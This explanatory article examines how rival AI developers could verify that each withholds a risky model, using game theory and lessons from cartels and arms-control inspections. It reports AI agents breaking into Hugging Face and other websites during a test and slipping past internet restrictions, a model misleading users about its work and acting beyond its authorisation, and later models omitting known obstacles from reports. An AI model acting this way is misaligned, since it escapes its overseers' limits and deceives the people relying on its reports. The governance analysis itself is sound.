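# How rival AI developers could verify that each is withholding a risky system

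## What does it mean to withhold an AI system, and to verify it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. A developer withholds a system when it refrains from some stated use of it, such as selling it to customers, giving it to its own staff or training it further. In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies joined calls for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). AI company staff had already addressed the subject in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

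A company that withholds a risky system alone may only hand the lead to a competitor, so it matters whether rivals can check one another. Checking is difficult. Anyone can see which models a company sells, but outsiders mostly rely on the company itself to learn which models it has trained and what its engineers are doing with them now.

### How a model gets from training to release

A model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict enormous quantities of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers can make several finished models from one base model. Running a finished model to produce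 output is called inference.

Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the chips that do it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of text (a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about 2. Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If staff then put 10 billion tokens a day through it, a year of use would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 6% of the training run. Heavy use by automated agents would raise that share, but a company can still get a good deal of work out of a finished model with a small fraction of the chips that trained it.

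Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such tests on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. The model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI therefore rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Models at that level need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

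Internal deployment means running the model inside the company for the company's own work, such as writing code or doing AI research. It can start well before release. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) includes a chart of the company's code output that separately marks when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model launched. In March, Anthropic was polling its research employees about their work with the model. Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in April Anthropic withheld the model from release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic's researchers had been using it for at least a month.

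Developers often give selected outsiders access to a model, or to some of its capabilities, after internal use begins and before public release. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The general launch was also staged. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow over the coming days.

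### A ladder of withholding

A company can promise to withhold a system at any of these stages. From the latest stage to the earliest, it can promise no public release, no limited access, no internal deployment or no further training. The earlier the stage, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

A company would break a promise of no public release if it put the model into a product, offered it to programmers through an API, or posted its weights online for download. Any customer, including a competitor, could notice this, probably within days. The breach would be harder to detect if the company altered the withheld model slightly and sold it under a new version number, because buyers would have little besides the model's behaviour to judge by.

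If withholding rules out even limited access, a violation is a private arrangement, such as a trial for a favoured client or a copy given to a government agency under a confidentiality agreement. A rival learns of it only if a recipient talks, and some never will. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. The agency is unlikely to discuss which model it uses.

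Violating a rule against internal deployment looks like ordinary work. Engineers ask the withheld model to write code, or agents built on it run experiments overnight. Colleagues and anyone with access to the usage logs would notice. The rule is also hard to define precisely, because a company has to run a model to test it, and testing a model's research ability looks much like using it for research. Outsiders have occasionally noticed models running inside OpenAI, but only because something went wrong, and rivals can hardly rely on that. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that hundreds of the company's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their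 websites.

A promise not to train the system further is the most demanding of the four. A company breaks it by updating the weights again. Depending on how the parties draft the rule, a company may also break it by using the base model to build another model, or by training a successor on the withheld model's output. The people who run the computing clusters would know if this happened. Suppliers of chips and electricity might be able to tell that the machines are busy, but not what they are doing.

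OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows how much the wording of a pause matters. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, while a few small experimental runs stayed on hold. These choices may have been sensible, but a competitor that had promised to stop training for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know which runs counted, and the only account of them came from OpenAI.

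A developer also need not take these steps in order. It can halt training while still selling the models it already has, or shelve a product while increasing its training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved, with its base model kept

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release. According to Digital Trends, the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs with less help. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes continued tasks without checking with them, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", Rai reported.

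On the ladder, this is withholding from public release. Jain spoke of a particularly high bar for models that OpenAI releases to users, but that does not commit OpenAI to limits on what its staff may run. OpenAI did not intend to withhold the model from further training; according to Digital Trends, it hoped to reuse the base model to build later GPT-6 models. The week before, OpenAI had also halted training of its most powerful models when an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions, but it treated that as a separate matter.

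OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg did not report whether the new model was built from the GPT-6.1 base, and a rival would have trouble telling by testing GPT-6.2.

It would also have trouble telling whether the new model meets the standard that the old one failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model and its smaller sibling. OpenAI found that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That fault is at least similar to the one for which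 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, though perhaps much milder. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided the result, so an outsider has to take its word.

In the same report, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The word "externally" leaves open whether a model that OpenAI kept in-house met the threshold earlier.

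### The parts of a verifiable claim

A rival therefore cannot yet check the claim "We are holding this model back." A verifiable claim needs a rule precise enough that a violation can be identified, a party that claims to follow it, a party that checks, and evidence that the checker can get and has reason to trust. It also needs a permitted delay, the longest time that may pass between a violation and its discovery. Finally, the parties need some idea of how often the checker will fail to report a breach (a missed violation) or report one when the developer kept the rule (a false alarm).

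Two claims about the same imaginary model, filled in part by part, come out very differently:

| Part | "We have not released the model" | "Our staff do not use the model for AI research" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No customer access through any product, programming interface or download | No runs outside an agreed list of safety tests |
| Party making the claim | The developer | The developer |
| Party checking | Any rival with a customer account | Someone with access to internal records, such as an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company) |
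| Evidence | Product menus, price lists, download sites | Usage logs, chip records, interviews with staff |
| Permitted delay | Days are achievable | The parties must settle it, and weeks may be too long |
| Missed violation | The developer sells the same weights under a new name | Engineers log research work as testing |
| False alarm | A new model happens to behave like the withheld one | A genuine safety test looks like research |

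For a given body of evidence, reducing missed violations means making more false accusations. A checker who accepts every log entry labeled "test" will miss violations, while one who treats every unexplained run as a breach will accuse honest companies. Companies that expect false accusations have less reason to join.

The permitted delay matters more than it would in a slower field. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. Suppose a developer that cheats keeps to that trend while its rivals make no progress. After $t$ months its models can handle tasks $2^{t/4}$ times as long as its rivals' models can, which is about 1.2 times as long after one month, 1.7 times after three and 2.8 times after six. A developer working in secret might well progress more slowly than the industry's trend, but inspecting it only twice a year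 would still leave room for a sizeable lead.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In the June essay, Anthropic also said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and safety research could catch up. It described systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that would prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

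Here Anthropic predicts its own conduct without making a pledge, and it has to do nothing until somebody builds the systems. "At or near the frontier" is also vague. Whether one laggard that refuses inspection would release everyone else from the bargain depends on who draws the line. Anthropic's reason for not going first is that one company could pause immediately, but this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who leads.

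Anthropic distinguishes detectability from verifiability and calls detectability the lower standard. Detection means noticing that a violation has probably occurred, for example through a leaked message about a secret training run. Verification has to give even a party with strong reasons for distrust enough evidence to conclude that the rule is being kept. If a check catches only some violations, finding none is little evidence of compliance.

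Anthropic considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies. It says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that anyone who continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic gives no measurements for the comparison with silos, and how far it holds depends on how much computing power a forbidden run would need.

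Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI's summer pause had all three in a loose sense. The Hugging Face incident triggered it, and OpenAI lifted it for the large run after judging that the company had met new safety and security requirements. This can work when a company is restraining itself, but between competitors it would leave each firm to judge its own compliance while having a financial interest in the result.

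Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agrees with the warning but thinks Anthropic understated the barriers. He points out that the essay never mentions China, though Anthropic does say that laboratories in multiple countries would have to stop under the same conditions. He considers a global pause unachievable without China, and he argues that nobody could enforce one without monitoring the supply chain for AI chips. A pact between two American companies could have a narrower aim, but each would still have to worry about developers outside it.

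Anthropic also doesn't specify which rung of the ladder its pause would occupy. Pausing "frontier AI development" might mean only stopping large training runs. Yet in the March poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. If it was anywhere near fourfold, a company could stop every large training run, privately keep using its best model for research, and come out of the pause well ahead. For this reason, some argue that internal deployment makes verification impossible.

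## How reliable must checking be for restraint to hold?

No method of checking catches every violation, so companies that agree to hold back need to know how many can go undetected before cheating becomes worthwhile. Their position resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the comparison in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

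Players who meet only once will both defect, but companies that compete month after month can do better, because each can hold back as long as the others do and resume racing if they don't. How well that threat deters cheating depends on how likely the others are to notice it. Economists have long studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but can each gain by quietly undercutting the rest.

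### Telling cheating from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that collusion works in some industries and fails in others because of differences in policing, which he treated as a problem of information. When a seller secretly cuts its price, the other members of the cartel notice only that some of their customers have left, and customers also leave for other reasons.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a game of dice against someone who may have loaded the die. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky. Losing 40 in 100 is more suspicious, and after losing 400 in 1,000 the player would surely walk away. The player loses 40% of the rounds each time, but the chance of doing that badly with a fair die falls from about 8% after 50 rounds to 2% after 100 and almost zero after 1,000.

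AI developers have few chances to detect cheating from each other's releases. A wholesaler can look at hundreds of sales, but a frontier developer releases only a handful of major models a year. If a competitor's next model is surprisingly good, its engineers may have used a forbidden system to build it, or they may just have had a good idea. Waiting for more models would help show which, but by then a cheating developer could be far ahead.

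Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how a cartel can cooperate when its members can't be sure whether one of them has cheated. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

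If the firms choose the trigger for punishment well, cheating is unprofitable and none of them cheats. Demand still falls from time to time, and the firms then punish one another even though all of them kept the agreement. If they let these drops go unpunished, cheating would become profitable. Similarly, an agreement between AI developers that is strict enough to deter cheating would sometimes collapse even though every company had complied.

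In Green and Porter's model, every member of the cartel sees the same price, but a rumour of a secret training run may reach only one AI developer. If that developer resumes racing because of the rumour, the others see what looks like an unprovoked breach.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers agree not to use a certain kind of model for their own research. The numbers below are invented.

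| Number | In the game | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What each company earns per period while both hold back | Profit from existing products, with a lower risk of disaster |
| 5 | What a company earns per period while cheating unseen | The same profit, plus faster research than its rival |
| 1 | What each earns per period after the agreement breaks down | Thin profits and higher risk in an open race |
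| 0.9 | The discount factor: a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now | Patience, and the chance that the contest will still be going on |
| $p$ | The chance per period that the other company detects cheating | How good the inspectors, logs and leaks are |

Detection ends the agreement for good, and both companies race from the next period on. Holding back for ever is worth $3 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.9^2 \times 3 + \dots = 3/(1-0.9) = 30$. Racing for ever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A company that cheats until its rival notices gets a total value $V$, where

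$$V = 5 + 0.9\,[\,p \times 10 + (1-p)V\,], \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{5+9p}{0.1+0.9p}.$$

The company gains nothing by cheating if $V$ is at most 30. This requires $5 + 9p \le 3 + 27p$, or $p \ge 2/18$, about 11%. The threshold is 2/18 because each period of cheating gains the company 2 and risks losing 20, the difference between 30 and 10, which is worth 18 after discounting.

An 11% chance of detection in each period is surprisingly low, since inspectors could miss the cheating in eight periods out of nine and still deter it. But the required chance depends heavily on how patient the developers are. With a discount factor of $\delta$, it is $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 25% when $\delta$ is 0.8 and 100% when $\delta$ is 0.5. A company could have a discount factor of 0.5 if it thinks there is an even chance, every period, that somebody wins the race outright.

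The detection rate needed also depends on how much the companies give up by complying. If the payoff from holding back were 4 rather than 3, inspectors would need to detect cheating only about 4% of the time. This is an argument for agreements that slow development without halting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", despite the conditional offer that Anthropic, the company he runs, had made in June. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

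### When the cheat keeps its lead

A cartel member loses most of its advantage once the price war starts, but an AI developer keeps the model it built by cheating and whatever its researchers learned. Suppose this lead makes racing worth 2.5 per period to the cheater instead of 1. Its future after detection is then worth 25, so detection reduces its payoff by only 5, or 4.5 after discounting. To deter cheating, $p$ must be at least $2/4.5$, or about 44%.

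More generally, if the cheat earns $L$ per period after detection, the required chance is

$$p \ge \frac{2}{9(3-L)}.$$

The required detection rate reaches 100% when $L$ is about 2.78. Above that, even certain detection one period later comes too late to deter cheating. When $L$ is 3 or more, a company that cheats loses nothing when its rival finds out, so no detection rate is enough, however patient the company is.

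The 11% figure assumes that the lead disappears, which is hard to believe if detection is slow. At that rate, a cheat would go nine periods on average before its rival noticed. If a period is a month, Anthropic's four-month doubling would by then let the cheat's models handle tasks nearly five times as long as those of a rival that stood still. At 44%, the average is a little over two months and the ratio is about 1.5. Quick detection therefore makes punishment more likely and also leaves the cheat with a smaller lead to keep. The parties could also try to take the lead away, for instance by requiring a company in breach to delete the model, but someone would then have to verify the deletion.

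### What false alarms cost

Now return to the original case and suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement. The value of honest restraint, $H$, falls:

$$H = 3 + 0.9\,[\,0.05 \times 10 + 0.95H\,], \quad\text{so}\quad H = \frac{3.45}{0.145} \approx 23.8.$$

Cheating must now be worth no more than 23.8 instead of 30, and solving as before shows that $p$ must be at least about 21%. Here $p$ is the chance that cheating sets off any alarm during a period, whether or not the checker understands the cause. For a false-alarm rate $q$, the condition simplifies to $p \ge 1/9 + 2q$, so each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required $p$ by two percentage points.

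Making inspectors more suspicious can therefore cause an agreement to fail. Inspectors who detect cheating 15% of the time and raise false alarms 1% of the time would be reliable enough for this agreement to hold, because the minimum detection rate it needs is 13%. If they became more suspicious, so that they detected cheating 25% of the time but raised false alarms 8% of the time, the agreement would fail, because the minimum would rise to 27%.

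At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agreement lasts only 20 periods on average even if nobody cheats. Green and Porter's temporary punishments would reduce the harm from false alarms. If the developers race for five periods after an alarm and then return to restraint, honest restraint is worth 26.9 rather than 23.8. But the milder punishment deters less, so the required detection rate rises to 37%. Returning to restraint would also benefit a developer that had cheated, because it would preserve its lead.

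A lasting lead and false alarms are far worse together than either is alone. With a lead worth 2.5 per period, a cheat's future after detection is worth 25, while an honest company exposed to 5% false alarms can expect only 23.8. Because the cheat is better off even after its rival finds out, detecting every violation would not keep the agreement from failing.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and companies would disagree about them. Still, the example suggests that moderately good checking can be enough when cheating gives no lasting advantage, but that even very good checking may not be enough when the advantage lasts.

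### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

So far, better information about a rival has helped. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that it does not always help. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to the losers, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

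Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore undercut the leader's safety this way unless $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $\Delta/e$ (or full safety, if its lead is larger than $e$). With full enmity ($e = 1$) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. As the lead shrinks, so does the leader's safety, and teams that know they are almost equally capable drop nearly all their precautions.

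Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. How far this holds depends on what the teams knew to begin with. These are the chances of disaster that the model implies for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What the teams know | Full enmity ($e = 1$) | Half enmity ($e = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
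| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

(In equilibrium, teams that know nothing choose safety $1/(2e)$, and a team that knows only its own capability chooses $c/(1+e)$.)

The danger is lowest when developers know no one's capability, not even their own, but every developer knows something about its own models. If a company already knows its own capability, learning its rival's doesn't change the danger at full enmity and reduces it at half enmity. But when capabilities vary more widely, from 0 to 2, and enmity is full, learning the rival's capability raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

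The model also describes a single race with no agreement, in which no team can make its precautions depend on another's. The teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas verification is meant to show whether rivals are keeping a rule. In the repeated game, restraint is possible because developers can learn whether others are keeping the rule. Anyone who inspects a withheld system will probably also learn how good it is, so it would make sense for an inspector to tell competitors whether a company complied and as little as possible about what its system can do.

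### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier developers already have safety rules that depend partly on facts about one another. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and an appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors.

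OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause about rivals since April 2025, in a section on changes at the frontier. The table compares it with the clauses in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Fact about rivals | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or imminently will, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Anthropic delays development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
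| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delays as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay |
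| Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

Under the lead clause, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it knows that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which requires knowing what its competitors are training and what they run in-house. Similarly, a single secretive competitor is enough to stop the clause on competitors' safety measures from applying. The clauses therefore leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which nobody is sure what the others have. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

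But the clauses also give competitors a reason to be open, because a company that can show Anthropic that its safeguards are strong may oblige Anthropic to match them.

These clauses have mattered more since Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026. "Highly capable" refers to the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A company crosses it, roughly, when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expects. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points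 out that both statements can be true because the lead clause and the threshold are both forward-looking. But to work out whether Anthropic now owes anyone a delay, a competitor would need to know how soon those future models will arrive.

Even insiders struggle with this judgment. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, had extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always recognise a significant acceleration promptly in the past, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. If the company and its reviewers can disagree despite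 having this much evidence, "clear evidence" about a competitor's unreleased models would be hard to obtain.

Companies may also have reasons not to examine their own models too closely. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as another reason for rewriting the policy. Making the duties depend on competitors weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because two of the clauses still apply only to models that Anthropic itself classes as highly capable.

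The policy also requires Anthropic to discuss competitors if it concludes that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small compared with everyone else's. In its regular risk report, Anthropic must then state what it knows about competitors' present and future capabilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The policy sets no standard of evidence for the comparison.

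OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, since a competitor's bad conduct can loosen OpenAI's rules. It is easier to apply because the trigger is a release, which everyone can see, although outsiders may still misjudge the safeguards behind it. A dangerous system that a competitor keeps for its own staff doesn't trigger the clause. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is useful because it gives the accused company a chance to answer before a false alarm spreads. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

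That wording may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though on 1 September OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version. Around the start of December the company called on leading developers to adopt common capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to a Ukrainian-language report by RBC-Ukraine (2026), the aim is to keep cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. In the worked example, common thresholds would reduce the advantage of cheating over restraint, but only for companies that believe their rivals are observing the thresholds too.

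## How have rivals in other fields checked each other's restraint?

Oil exporters, chemical companies and nuclear powers have all agreed to hold something back, and then needed to know whether their rivals were doing the same. They used outside estimates, auditors they hired and resident inspectors, and in one case they did almost no checking.

### Counting other countries' oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) props up the price of oil by limiting its members' output. Russia and several other exporters join in through a wider group, OPEC+. As in any cartel, each country has a reason to exceed its quota.

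According to *OPEC Oil Production Data*, a 2018 paper from the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, many governments keep their production figures secret or publish numbers that analysts distrust. OPEC's secretariat therefore relies on "secondary sources". In 2018 these were four commercial data firms, the US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency, which mainly advises oil-importing countries. Such organisations track tankers, question traders and estimate how much oil a country uses at home. OPEC (2025) publishes their estimates in its monthly report alongside members' own figures.

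Because the estimates come out every month, most overproduction comes to light quickly. From January 2024 to February 2025, seven members exceeded their quotas by a combined average of about 300,000 barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers outline new compensation plans* (2025). That adds up to nearly 130 million barrels, or about three days of the whole group's output at roughly 40 million barrels a day.

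Stopping the overproduction is harder. OPEC+ cannot fine its members, so it asks them to make up for the excess by producing less than their quotas later. The seven promised to do so until June 2026, but Argus Media noted that Iraq and Kazakhstan in particular had largely failed to keep earlier such promises.

The estimates can also differ widely. FactSet, a financial data company, compared three sets of figures for the United Arab Emirates in 2024. The country reported exceeding its quota by 17,000 barrels a day, while OPEC's secondary sources put the excess at 30,000 and the IEA put it at 323,000. OPEC+ had dropped the IEA as a source in 2022, so the official excess was small. If the IEA was right, a violation ten times the official size went unrecognised for most of a year. AI developers would benefit from agreeing on who will do the measuring before any of them has a reason to hide a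 violation.

### Cartels that hired an auditor

In 1971 three producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, signed a contract to divide the European market and coordinate price rises, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003). An independent body monitored detailed sales figures from each company. From the end of 1993 that body was AC Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, which also proposed market shares and mediated disputes. If a company sold more than its share, it compensated the others or the cartel reassigned some customers.

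AC Treuhand also hid the evidence by recording the agreed shares on "pink" and "red" papers that nobody could take out of its offices, and by refunding travel expenses so that the meetings would leave no trace, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003). The cartel lasted 29 years, covered more than 90% of the European market in 1999, and ended that year because its members could not agree on new quotas. Regulators learned of it only when Akzo, the largest producer, confessed in early 2000 and so escaped a fine. The Commission fined the others nearly €70 million in total, including €1,000 for AC Treuhand.

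In cartels for citric acid and for lysine, an animal-feed additive, members reported their own sales, and the others mostly could not verify the reports, as Harrington and Skrzypacz found in *Explaining Collusive Practices* (2011). A member that reported selling too much had to buy product from members that reported selling too little, so honesty could be expensive. Cheil, a Korean member of the lysine cartel, later said that it had understated its sales every time, although a company facing a fine for collusion has an interest in claiming that it did not keep to the agreement. AI companies would need an arrangement that competition law permits, but their auditor would face the same problem of getting honest figures.

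Auditors did not entirely solve this. A January 1994 memo recorded that Ajinomoto, the largest lysine producer, had hidden 3,500 tons from the auditors. Records that cartel members did not control could be more useful. In a cartel for sorbates, which are food preservatives, the German company Hoechst had access to Japan's export statistics, which showed more tonnage than Hoechst's Japanese partners had declared. The Japanese companies had no such figures for Hoechst.

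Members of some cartels tried to reveal as little as possible to each other. In one graphite cartel, members passed a calculator around the table, and each added its own sales to the total. Each company learned the size of the market and could work out its own share, but not anyone else's. A company whose share had shrunk could suspect cheating but could not tell who was responsible.

### Missiles at the factory gate

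American and Soviet arms treaties at first relied on what each side could see for itself, mostly by satellite. Later treaties added exchanges of data and on-site inspections. The treaties also set up bodies where the two governments could raise questions about compliance, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

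The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites, so both countries agreed to let inspectors in. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) records that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

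Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this right lasted 13 years, so it ended in 2001. By 2013 the United States was complaining that Russia was violating the treaty, and it withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Russia denied the violations. By then neither side had inspectors who could settle the dispute, so each had to rely on its own intelligence.

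### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting material from civilian nuclear industry to weapons. Its inspectors start with a plant's opening stock of plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there now. The operator keeps the accounts, and the inspectors check them against their own measurements. The figures never match exactly because every measurement has some error, so the agency had to decide how much missing material matters.

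The IAEA uses two standards for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Detection time is how long the agency may take to discover a diversion. It has generally aimed for a month for material that is almost ready for use in a weapon, three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

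In 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers for both standards and for the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. AI developers have no equivalent of any of these four numbers, and would first have to decide how much forbidden computing is significant.

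Even with such standards, a very large plant can lose track of a bomb's worth of material. If it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

Accounting cannot detect material that a country never declared. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Iraq hid much of a nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, despite IAEA inspections in the 1980s.

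### A treaty without inspectors

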